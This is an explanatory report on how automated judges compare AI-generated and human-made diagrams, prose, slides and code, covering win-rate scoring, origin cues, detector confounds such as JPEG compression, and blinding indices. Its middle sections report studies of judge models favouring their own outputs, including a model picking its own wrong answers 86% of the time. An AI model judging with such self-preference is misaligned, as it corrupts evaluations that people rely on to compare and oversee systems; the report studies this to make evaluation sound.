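# Origin cues and judge bias when AI-generated work is compared with human-made work

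## How generated and human-made work is compared, and which differences should count

Generative models now make diagrams, reports, slide decks and computer programs of the kind people make for a living. Researchers measure the quality of that work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The rule is simple when a task has one right answer, but a marketing plan or a diagram of a machine-learning method has no single right answer, so a person or an automated judge has to assess it.

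The judge is often automated. It may be a language model or, for images, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. The benchmark's builder gives it a task, one or more attempts at the task and a list of criteria, and it returns a verdict, usually with a short justification. The work being judged, such as a diagram, an essay or a piece of code, is called the artefact. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of judging, in which the judge scores one artefact alone (pointwise), picks the better of two (pairwise) or ranks a longer list (listwise). In a side-by-side comparison, which is pairwise, the judge sees two artefacts made for the same request and picks one or calls a tie.

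Many benchmark builders compare a model's work with a person's. The human work gives the score a reference point that a bare "7 out of 10" lacks, and it often exists already. *PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) took its human work from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its benchmark, PaperBananaBench, compares 292 published diagrams with diagrams that a model drew from the same text and caption. It uses comparison rather than absolute scoring because judgements of visual design are so subjective. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, used the work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average. Its further reason for comparison is that a score relative to a baseline has no fixed ceiling, since a builder can swap in a stronger baseline later.

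GDPval's main graders are human experts, who needed more than an hour for each comparison, and that time is the main reason to automate the grading. OpenAI trained an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

### From ten verdicts to a win rate

PaperBananaBench gives each generated diagram 100 points for a win against the human reference, 50 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The win rate is the average over all diagrams. If the judge gives a model four wins, three ties and three losses on ten diagrams, the win rate is (4 × 100 + 3 × 50 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 55, which means the model's diagrams were judged slightly better than the human references overall.

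Other benchmarks treat ties differently, and the same ten verdicts then give quite different numbers:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts half | (4 + 1.5) / 10 | 55 |
| Only wins count | 4 / 10 | 40 |
| A tie counts as a win | (4 + 3) / 10 | 70 |
| Ties drop out | 4 / 7 | 57 |

Evaluations differ in how they count ties. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI output per unit of energy, credits a tie with the full value of the task. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) leaves ties out and reports them separately.

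How ties are counted matters most near 50%, where people start to say that a model has caught up with humans. In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, so experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%. The *GDPval* poster at ICLR 2026 reports that the top model won or tied roughly 74% and draws a "parity line" at 50%. But a model can cross that line while losing more often than it wins, if enough comparisons end in ties. From here on, "win rate" counts each tie as half a win, so 50% means that the model wins as often as it loses.

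Parity with human-made work is relative, so it doesn't show that the generated work is good. PaperBananaBench's judge can call a tie when both diagrams are good or when both are bad, and either kind of tie scores 50 points.

The results table for PaperBananaBench includes a "Human" row with 50.0 in every column. No judge measured this score; each verdict splits 100 points between two sides, so the human reference compared with itself must tie. *GenFig1* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the opening figures of scientific papers, does measure human scores. Its judge rates each figure alone, and the human figures score between 78.0 (for interestingness) and 99.5 (for faithfulness). The benchmark also scores visual similarity to the human original, where the human figure gets 100 because it is compared with itself.

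Because the human score is fixed at 50, any bias the judge has for or against human work shows up only in the models' scores. Suppose that, in the same ten verdicts, the judge turns two of the three ties into losses for the model because it recognises the machine's work. The model's score falls from 55 to 45, which puts it behind people instead of ahead of them, even though the diagrams are unchanged.

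Every model on the leaderboard is compared with the same human references, so a bias for or against machine-made work would affect every score. Suppose, ignoring ties, that machine origin multiplies the odds of a win by 1.5. A model that deserves a score of 50 then gets 60, one that deserves 10 gets about 14, and one that deserves 90 gets about 93. The models stay in the same order, but their scores overstate how well they do against people. PaperBanana, the drawing system that Zhu and colleagues built, scored 60.2 overall, while the image generator inside it scored 43.2 working alone. A uniform bias of that size would not explain PaperBanana's gain over the plain generator, but it would be enough to raise a system that only equals human illustrators to about 60. Readers cannot tell from the score whether such a bias exists, or in which direction.

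The bias may also differ between models. If one model's output looks less machine-made, the bias may affect its results less, which can change how the models rank. Judges do distort rankings in practice, whatever the cause. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared the raw verdicts of one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. It found that the judge's win rates could rank the models in a different order than the human votes did.

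### Origin cues and origin bias

An origin cue is any feature from which a judge can tell whether a person or a model made an artefact. Origin bias is a change in the verdict that perceived origin causes while quality stays the same. The second half of that definition does the work, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, give it a formal shape. They write the verdict as a function

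$$J = f(Q, Z, C)$$

where $Q$ is how well the responses do the task, $Z$ stands for attributes that are irrelevant to the task, and $C$ is the context in which the judge sees them. Ideally only $Q$ matters. A judge is biased when changes in $Z$ or $C$ shift its verdicts systematically while $Q$ stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues keep this apart from plain error, where the judge gets $Q$ wrong because it lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability.

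Origin cues come in three kinds, and each turns up in every medium:

| | Diagram | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label cue**: origin stated in words | The heading "Human-drawn Diagram" in the judge's prompt | A model's name in the filename | A header comment that credits a coding assistant |
| **Format cue**: container or rendering | A shape that image generators cannot produce | A word-processor file beside a plain-text one | A single pasted file beside a full project folder |
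| **Style cue**: the artefact itself | Glossy icons and soft gradients | Frequent em dashes | A comment above every line |

Some of these cues come from working benchmarks. PaperBananaBench's judge prompts contain the "Human-drawn" heading. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) studies filenames by having judges score one text under different author labels. GDPval reports em dashes in the output of OpenAI's models, first-person phrasing in Claude's, and occasional documents in which Grok called itself Grok. *WorkFactory* (2026) instructs its judge not to infer a model's identity "from style, filenames, metadata, or self-description".

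Some origin cues can be removed with less change to the work than others. A benchmark builder can delete a label without altering the work. For example, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that Chatbot Arena discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4% of votes. Changing a format means rendering the artefact again, which is usually harmless, but removing a style cue means rewriting the work itself. Patwardhan and colleagues ran a comparison that was blind in the ordinary sense, with no origin label shown. They removed model names from filenames but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that their experts may still have guessed the source.

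### Deciding which differences should count

Anyone building a comparison who finds a difference between the human-made and generated work has to decide whether it affects quality before doing anything about it. Garbled labels in a diagram do affect quality. They also reveal that a machine made the diagram, but filtering them out would hide a real fault. Whether a picture is a PNG or a JPEG file is irrelevant if the two look alike. Differences in polish, length or layout are harder to classify, because part of the judge's reaction to them is legitimate and part may not be.

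Most differences can be judged by asking whether the intended user would still care about them if both artefacts had the same maker. Em dashes shouldn't count, because nobody who received two reports from the same accountant would choose between them on punctuation. Garbled labels in a diagram should, since a reader needs to read them whoever drew it. Five harder cases show what else the test needs.

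A visible watermark makes a methodology diagram less useful to its intended user, an author who will print it in a paper. PaperBananaBench's readability criteria fail a diagram for watermarks that clutter the space. If the watermark names an image generator, it is also a label cue to the diagram's origin. The clutter should count against the diagram but the name should not, so a stock-photo agency's watermark on a human-made figure should lower the score by just as much. A watermark hidden in the pixels, where readers can't see it, should not affect the score.

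If an author were choosing between a very wide figure and a compact one by the same colleague, they would ask whether the labels stay legible at page width and how much of the page each figure takes up. Those differences should count in a comparison of generated and human-made figures too. The ratio of width to height has no value of its own, but it gives away which figure is human-made whenever generators cannot match it. Zhu and colleagues dropped figures with such ratios from PaperBananaBench for this reason.

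The difference between a vector file and a bitmap can matter, unlike the difference between two bitmap formats. A vector file stores shapes as objects that an author can move and relabel, which is important to anyone who expects to revise the figure. Zhu and colleagues name the lack of editable output as the most prominent limitation of their own system. A judge that sees both figures as rendered pictures cannot reward editability, so a builder who wants it to count has to check it separately.

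Readers prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reason. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting as separate terms to the statistical model behind the site's rankings. Length was the dominant style factor. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the frontier models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They also warn that length can go together with substance, as when an answer to a reasoning question shows its steps. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) addresses the same problem by estimating what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so it probably removed more noise than signal. Still, requiring answers to have the same length is stricter than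 requiring them to have the same maker. Someone comparing two drafts by one writer would welcome an extra paragraph that explains a step and resent one that pads, but a correction for length treats both alike.

Whether a comment above every line of code should count in the comparison depends on the intended user. A student following a tutorial would want the comments, while a maintainer of production software would want most of them removed, whoever wrote the code. A builder who has not named the intended user cannot apply the test.

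Which differences should count depends on the criterion as much as on the user. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a change in a text's register, such as its formality, is central to judging tone but irrelevant to judging whether a claim fits its evidence. PaperBananaBench has four criteria (faithfulness, conciseness, readability and aesthetics), so a glossy finish may properly win the aesthetics verdict but should not influence the faithfulness one. Chen and colleagues also stress that the size of an edit doesn't show whether it matters, since two words can change what a claim means while a rewritten paragraph may change nothing, so they had human annotators decide which edits altered the correct verdict.

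A valid judge must respond to relevant differences as well as ignore irrelevant ones. A judge that always answered "tie" would show no origin bias, but it would also miss every relevant difference. One study's main result is that, across seven judges compared at a similar level of stability, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

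One objection to the same-maker test is that some people care who made a thing. A reader may want a poem to have a human author, and that preference isn't a mistake about quality. The test excludes such preferences on purpose, which suits a benchmark meant to measure how good the work is. A study of what people value once they know the source needs to keep the source labels.

### Why a preference does not prove a bias

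PaperBanana's diagrams scored 80.7 for conciseness against the human references. The judge may be biased towards machine-made diagrams, or researchers may put too much into their figures while PaperBanana does not. The win rate is equally consistent with both explanations, because a biased judge and an unbiased one return the same verdicts whenever the favoured source is also the better one.

Pairs used to test a judge for bias can also differ in quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes pairs that an unbiased judge is supposed to call a tie. Some contain the same response twice, so a tie is clearly correct. Others pair an answer from Gemini Pro with one from Claude. Picking a winner in those pairs shows origin bias only if the two answers are equally good, which they may not be.

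The reverse mistake is also possible, since a judge can favour one side without reacting to origin. Zhu and colleagues report that the most common faults in their generated diagrams are small connection errors, such as an arrow pointing the wrong way, and that the model that checks PaperBanana's drafts often misses them. If the judge also misses them, generated diagrams will score too high. In Zhou and colleagues' terms this is error, not bias, and hiding who made each diagram would not correct it.

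All these cases lack a measure of quality independent of the judge's verdict. Researchers can get one in three ways.

The easiest method is to swap the label. The experimenter shows the judge the same artefact twice, once as a person's work and once as a model's. Since only the label differs, any systematic change in the verdict must come from it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used this method with literary passages, which people and models assessed with no label, the true label and a false one. Because the style stays constant, this method can't measure how style affects the verdict.

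When a task has a checkable solution, an answer key can serve as an objective measure of quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programs with tests to study self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When the largest Qwen2.5 model picked its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, so most of its apparent self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time. Not all of that 86% is bias, since a model that has failed a problem may be unable to see why. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than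 a similarly inferior one from another model. Diagrams and essays rarely come with an answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments", trusted ratings that serve as a proxy for true quality, and its results depend on how good those ratings are.

When work has no answer key, the remaining way to check a judge for bias is to compare it with people who do not know who made what. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between two products, one described by a person and the other by a model. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 chose the product that GPT-4 had described in 88% of valid trials, while human research assistants, working blind, preferred GPT-4's descriptions in 28%. For scientific papers presented through their abstracts, the figures were 77% and 60%. Laurito and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was biased in the product comparison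 but left the question open for papers, since people also preferred the model's abstracts, which may have been better. The treatment of ties also affects the comparison, because people could answer "no preference" but the models had to choose. Without those answers, the human figure for abstracts rises from 60% to about 65%, closer to GPT-4's 77%.

The human baseline in that study was small, a few hundred choices by research assistants, and is described there as preliminary. Larger panels also have limits. People can recognise a model's style, as GDPval's experts perhaps did. And when two experts agree on only 71% of comparisons, a judge that disagrees with one of them may agree with the other.

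## Finding the cues that reveal who made an artefact

Origin can only bias a judge if something in the prompt, the file or the work itself reveals it. A builder can look for such cues before collecting any verdicts, in five steps:

1. List the features that might differ between the human and the generated artefacts.
2. Tabulate each feature separately for the two sides.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the sides apart from metadata alone, such as file type, file size and dimensions.
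4. Train a second classifier on the content, meaning the pixels, the words or the code.
5. Ask the judge itself to guess who made each artefact.

The order of the steps matters because a cue found in an early step can account for a result in a later one. For example, a classifier that separates AI-generated from human-made pictures with 99% accuracy may have picked up only a difference in compression.

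Much of the experience with such audits comes from research on detectors, programs that label an image as real or generated. A detector can score well by relying on the format of its test images, so researchers have learned to check for this. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace the problem back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the forged and untouched photographs in one dataset had different JPEG quality levels.

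### From a list of features to a metadata classifier

For PaperBananaBench, the list would include each diagram's width, height, resolution, file type, compression, fonts, background colour and icon style. For code, *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) already provides a list, which covers surface statistics (such as line length and the share of blank lines and comments), naming habits (such as the length of variable names) and structure (such as the number of loops and imports).

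The judge's prompt can also reveal who made an artefact. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed judge models two programs, named the two models that had written them, and asked which model wrote which program. An early version of the prompt listed the names in the same order as the programs, and most judges scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

When tabulating the features, a builder should look for values that occur only in the human-made work or only in the AI-generated work, because an average can hide them. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that in a sample of 250 photographs and 250 generated images, all the photographs had one JPEG quantisation table and all the generated images had another. This table is a set of numbers in the file's header that controls how coarsely the file stores fine detail. A program could sort the images perfectly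 from this table alone, without reading any pixels.

A metadata classifier also catches combinations of features that look harmless one at a time. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) tested this on CASIA v2.0, a collection of authentic and tampered photographs in which 60% of the tampered images and none of the authentic ones are TIFF files. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Knowing only whether a file was a TIFF gave an AUC of 0.80, and adding the rest of the metadata raised it to 0.92.

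For any classifier in the audit, both artefacts for the same request should go into the same set, either training or test, as in Barkhordar and Thapa's study. Otherwise a classifier that has memorised the topic of a human figure may mislabel the generated figure on the same topic. The builder also needs to know how much scores vary by chance. With PaperBananaBench's 292 pairs, randomly guessing which diagram is human-made gives a score within about 6 points of 50% in 19 runs out of 20, so a score of 54% would be no evidence of a cue.

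### "Fake or JPEG?"

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) audited GenImage, a large dataset that pairs photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight image generators. Their audit is still a good model for the content step. The photographs were JPEGs of many sizes, while the generated images were PNGs in four fixed sizes, from 128×128 to 1024×1024 pixels. Unlike PNG compression, JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels.

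Five other datasets in their survey had much the same split. In one, most of the photographs were JPEGs re-saved as PNGs. A table of file types would show no difference between the two sides of that dataset, but the pixels would still contain traces of the JPEG compression.

Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Accuracy fell steeply even under light compression, because the detectors now labelled many generated images as real. That result was ambiguous, since compression might simply have destroyed the traces that generation leaves behind. So they took photographs of faces that had never been JPEGs in their test set's form, and gave them to a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney:

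| JPEG quality | Uncompressed | 95 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs correctly labelled real (%) | 80.45 | 94.84 | 98.93 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 100 |

Only the compression differs between columns, and the photographs contain no traces of generation for it to destroy, so the compression itself must be moving the detector towards "real". The detector had learned to associate JPEG traces with photographs. That association held in GenImage, but it is useless for telling whether a machine made a picture.

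In a controlled experiment with 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, *BIAS-ID* (2026) shows that the effect of JPEG compression on a detector's scores depends on which training images were compressed. Stronger compression at test time pushed the scores towards "real" when only the photographs in the training set had been compressed, and towards "fake" when only the generated images had been. This rules out the explanation that compression makes any image look more like a photograph, whatever the detector has learned.

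Grommelt and colleagues had to remove the compression cue before they could study size, because otherwise the detectors recognised nearly every photograph whatever its dimensions. They retrained the detectors on photographs and generated images all compressed at JPEG quality 96, sorted ImageNet photographs by width and height, and measured accuracy in each size range. A detector that relies on size should do worst on photographs the same size as the generated images in its training set.

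The detector trained on BigGAN's 128×128 images recognised most photographs but struggled with very small ones, and the detector trained on Midjourney's 1024×1024 images did worse on large ones. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion's 512×512 images showed no clear trend, probably because most of the photographs are close to that size. Some size ranges contained very few photographs, so the overall trend is better evidence than any single range.

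These cues had lowered some of the dataset's scores and inflated others. When Grommelt and colleagues matched compression and size in the training data, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though they used less than a quarter of the training images. But accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on images from Wukong, because both generators produce 512×512 images and the shared size had inflated the earlier score.

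Human-made and AI-generated sets can still differ after their formats and sizes are matched. Grommelt and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion was trained on one collection of photographs, LAION, while the real images in GenImage come from another. A detector might therefore learn the difference in style between the two collections. PaperBananaBench could have a similar problem because its human-made diagrams all come from one conference and may share conventions that have little to do with human authorship.

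One way to check what a classifier relies on is to replace the human-made references. If its success disappears, it was probably relying on something peculiar to the old ones. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested existing detectors on images from the same generators alongside photographs from different collections. For images from DALL·E 3, one detector's AUC was 0.999 with photographs from one collection and 0.476, slightly worse than chance, with photographs from another. They suggest that a JPEG cue may explain such swings.

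### The same confound in 2026

GenImage's format difference still affects research. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited detectors that are not trained on real and generated examples. One encodes and decodes each picture with part of an image generator and measures how much the picture changes, on the assumption that generated images change less.

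One version of this detector seemed to improve under compression when tested on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. Its AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 at JPEG quality 50, although compression destroys detail that a detector could use. Zhou and Wang attribute the rise to the photographs already being JPEGs, so that further compression at first damaged them less than it damaged the generated images, which were PNGs.

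They then re-encoded every image at quality 95 and repeated the test. The rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN. A second version of the detector, which used a different network to measure change, had lost accuracy under compression all along.

The format difference distorted the claim about robustness, but the overall scores alone would not have revealed this. Without added compression, re-encoding changed them by no more than 0.01. The audit is also closer to the situation of an automated judge than the experiments with trained detectors are, because nobody had taught the audited detectors that JPEG means "real". The unequal formats of the test images still altered their results.

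### Why resizing leaves traces

Most image models resize a picture before processing it, but its original size can still matter. The detectors in *Fake or JPEG?* resized every image to 224×224 pixels, which shrinks a 450×450 photograph by half but a 256×256 generated image by only an eighth. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, and enlarging fills in new ones between them. Both leave patterns, known as resampling traces, from which a model can infer something about the original size.

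*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) examined a detector whose generated training images were all 256×256, while many of its photographs were much larger. The detector learned to associate traces of shrinking with real images and traces of enlarging with generated ones. A careless attempt to equalise sizes can have the same effect. Guillaro and colleagues describe a dataset in which only the real images had been resized to a single resolution, which left resampling traces in them but not in the generated images.

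Traces of an image's size can be enough for a classifier to assign it to a source, even when the image has no meaningful content. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) tested three classifiers trained to identify which of several photo collections an image came from. All three assigned the vast majority of 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures, each 100×100 pixels, to DataComp, a collection in which that size is common.

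A diagram's original shape can remain visible after resizing. If a judge's software squeezes a diagram of 1600×400 pixels into a square of 800×800, the width halves and the height doubles, so every circle becomes an ellipse four times as tall as it is wide, and the lettering looks stretched. Adding blank bands above and below the diagram avoids the distortion, but the bands show the diagram's original proportions. Resizing alone would therefore not have solved the problem that led Zhu and colleagues to drop figures of unusual shape from PaperBananaBench.

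Newer benchmarks try to prevent these differences. *AIGI-26* (2026), for example, balances image sizes between the AI-generated and human-made sets, strips the metadata and uses one JPEG encoding throughout. The re-encoded images still need a new audit, because those that were already JPEGs can carry signs of double compression that reveal their origin (*Explaining AI-Image Detection*, 2026).

### Available cues and cues that a judge uses

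A detector's use of a cue shows that the cue is available, but not that a judge uses it. Researchers build detectors to find any difference between AI-generated and human-made work, whereas a judge receives a picture and a question about, say, readability. Traces of JPEG compression might help a detector without influencing the judge's answer.

Barkhordar and Thapa showed models pairs of programs, both written by models rather than people, and asked them to pick out their own. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy rose with how often the model's own program was the longer one (correlation 0.93). Models that wrote long, well-documented programs seemed to recognise their own work, while models that wrote short programs mostly chose the other model's.

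They then removed comments, documentation and type annotations, and gave local variables neutral names. Of the twelve results they retested, ten fell to between 44% and 58%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The other two followed a remaining difference in length. A simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters could still attribute most of the stripped pairs well above chance, so the code still contained plenty of evidence about its author that the models no longer used.

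Evidence of origin can also be present inside the judge. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. A simple linear rule applied to these numbers could separate the model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. The model's later computations could therefore use information about origin, but this finding doesn't show whether that information affects a verdict.

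### How recognisable machine-made text is

Models have become very good at recognising machine-written prose when asked. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time, without examples, tools or web access, and asked whether a person or a model had written it. The 36,427 documents included essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. It performed as well as Pangram 4.1, a detector trained for this task.

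The ability to tell human from machine text is recent. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. An older finding that judges lack this ability is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark that uses a current model as its judge. The models are unlikely to have relied on memorised test data, because accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on stories that appeared after their training data ended.

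The hardest texts were those in which a person had supplied the ideas but a model had written or edited the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 got 81% of these right. Some had only light edits, so what counts as this kind of text depends partly on the definition. The category still matters for benchmarks because a professional may have used a model to polish a "human" reference.

In their explanations, the models mostly cited familiar features. They took hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, openly stated themes and morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of a person's ideas. They also treated some punctuation as a sign of a particular company's models, associating curly quotation marks and a missing comma before the last item of a list with GPT, and dashes with spaces around them with Claude. Deleting the em dashes that GDPval noted in OpenAI's output would leave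 many of these cues in place.

However, a judge's explanation is weak evidence that a cue affected its answer. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026 and reran the test, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 answers to each question, no more than when they simply repeated the prompt. The same edit changed 29 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answers about who supplied the ideas from "human" to "AI". To find out whether a judge uses a cue, a builder has to change the cue and run the judge again.

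### Slides and code

How easily people recognise AI-generated slides seems to depend greatly on the tool. In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed eight participants one slide at a time and asked whether it was human-made or AI-generated. Some slides were human originals, and the others were reconstructions of human slides by three systems. Participants labelled 77.4% of Claude Code's reconstructions as AI-generated, compared with 33.3% of SlideCoder's, 10.7% of those by the researchers' own system, SlideForge, and 23.6% of the human originals. With only eight participants, these percentages are rough, but the gap between Claude Code and the originals is large.

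In *AI-Generated Slides*, Leinonen, Zhang and Hellas (2026) tested whole lecture segments in a university course on web development. Students guessed the origin of each segment's slides on a scale from 1 ("definitely human") to 7 ("definitely AI"). The generated slides averaged 3.8 and the instructor's 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers had matched the generated slides to the instructor's fonts, colours and annotations, and the instructor could delete content, so most of the style cues were gone before the students guessed.

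Students were also more likely to attribute slides to AI when they rated them lower (the correlation was −0.28). The human-made segment with the highest average on the AI scale had a fault that kept code from displaying correctly, and the generated segment with the lowest average contained a popular web comic. A judge may also associate poor quality with AI, so its correct guesses may sometimes reflect the quality of the work rather than an irrelevant cue.

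Cues in code are easy to measure but vary between settings. *Droid* (2025) found that variable name length and comment density consistently helped to distinguish AI-generated from human-written code. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), human programs tended to be longer, and the generated ones mostly lacked comments because the prompt had told the models to leave them out. Prompt instructions can therefore create or remove a cue. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that differences can also reverse. Researchers often find AI-generated code shorter or simpler than human code in general programming, but under some prompts and models, AI-generated database queries are more complex than human ones.

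Detectors of machine-written code often work poorly on code unlike their training data. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled 2 million code samples from people and 77 models, and trained detectors to tell human from machine code. The detectors performed far too poorly for practical use, especially on programming languages and types of software absent from their training data. Anyone building a benchmark should train the audit's classifier on that benchmark's own material, because an off-the-shelf detector can miss even a strong cue.

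### Asking the judge to guess

The last step tests the same judge that the benchmark will use. The builder shows it the artefacts exactly as it would see them in the benchmark, with the same resolution and rendering, but replaces the quality criteria with a question about who made each one. This should be a separate run, because asking about origin in the judging prompt would draw the judge's attention to something it should ignore. The builder has to remove any origin labels first. If PaperBananaBench's heading "Human-drawn Diagram" were left in, the judge could answer from the heading alone, and the test wouldn't show whether the picture itself reveals who made it.

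Desai and colleagues' prompt is a useful template. It asks for a judgement and a list of observations, each with a quotation from the text, its strength as evidence and whether it suggests a human or an AI author. Asking for explanations made the models more accurate, so the test measures what the judge can recognise when asked to explain its judgement. The observations may also include cues that the builder missed, which can be added to the list from the first step. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost only $27 for 1,000 documents.

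Raw accuracy is a poor way to score guesses about authorship. In one of Barkhordar and Thapa's tasks, a third of the programs were the model's own, so a model that always denied authorship would have scored 66.7%. They instead used balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on its own programs with its accuracy on the others and gives such a model 50%.

Clinical trials offer a measure that also makes room for "don't know". Researchers there often ask patients which treatment they think they received, to check whether the trial was really blind. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare several ways to summarise the answers. The Bang index, which Bang proposed in 2004, has a separate value for each group:

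$$B = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{correct guesses} + \text{wrong guesses} + \text{"don't know" answers}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which two judges each see 100 generated and 100 human diagrams, one at a time:

| | Judge A: generated | Judge A: human | Judge B: generated | Judge B: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "model" | 60 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
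| Answers "person" | 20 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers "don't know" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Blinding index** | **0.40** | **0.10** | **0.60** | **−0.60** |

Judge A's index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 for the generated diagrams and (45 − 35) / 100 = 0.10 for the human ones. The judge recognises many of the generated diagrams but is close to guessing on the human ones.

A value near 1 means almost every answer is correct, so the judge is not blind to that side. A value near 0 means either that correct and wrong guesses balance, as in random guessing, or that nearly every answer is "don't know". A value near −1 means almost every answer is wrong, and the other side's index shows which of two possible causes applies.

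If the other side is near 1, the judge gives the same answer to everything. Judge B does this to a lesser degree. It answers "model" as often for human diagrams as for generated ones, so it cannot tell them apart, and its 0.60 on generated diagrams is not a sign of strong recognition. Its two values add up to 0, while Judge A's add up to 0.50.

If both sides are near −1, the judge separates the two groups well but swaps their labels. It can still treat the groups differently, so it is not blind either. Barkhordar and Thapa found a milder form of this mislabelling with two pairs of models, on which every judge scored below chance.

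Zheng and colleagues' slide study shows why both values are necessary. Participants had no "don't know" option, so their percentages convert directly into an index of 0.53 for the human originals, 0.55 for Claude Code's slides and −0.79 for SlideForge's. People recognised Claude Code's work about as well as human work. But they mostly answered "human" for both SlideForge's slides and the originals, so the 0.53 for the originals is little evidence that they could tell the two apart.

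Muñoz Laguna and colleagues mention ±0.2 and ±0.3 as rough limits for successful blinding, but they advise against relying on cutoffs and prefer to report a confidence interval. In one trial they use as an example, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound imaging. The cardiologists' guesses about the source gave values of 0.07 and 0.09, close to what random guessing would produce.

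The index has a weakness that matters for automated judges. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, 0 is the right target only if a person with no information would choose both answers equally often. A judge that expects most pictures to be AI-generated will have a positive index on one side and a negative one on the other without having seen any cue. Telling the judge that the two sides are equally common may help, and reading the two values together guards against mistaking this expectation for a response to cues.

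A benchmark that uses side-by-side comparison also needs the guessing test on pairs, because the glossier of two diagrams may stand out even if neither looks unusual alone. The judge knows that exactly one diagram is human-made, so a guess about one is also a guess about the other, and a single index is enough. The builder should randomise the order so that a judge that always chooses the left-hand diagram scores near 0.

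A high index means that the comparison was not blind even with the labels removed, because the judge could still recognise who made the work, though it may not have let this affect its verdicts. A judge with a low index can still be biased. If glossy icons are more common in generated diagrams, a judge that likes them will tend to favour those diagrams, even if it cannot tell that they were generated.

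## Measuring how a stated author changes the verdict

A label swap measures how much a stated author changes the verdict while the work stays the same. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge sees true labels in one condition and swapped labels in another, where the model's work is labelled human and the person's work is labelled AI. Many designs add a blind condition with no labels. In this report, the label span is the rate at which the judge picks the model's work when it is labelled human minus the rate when it is labelled AI. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the label span is 20 percentage points.

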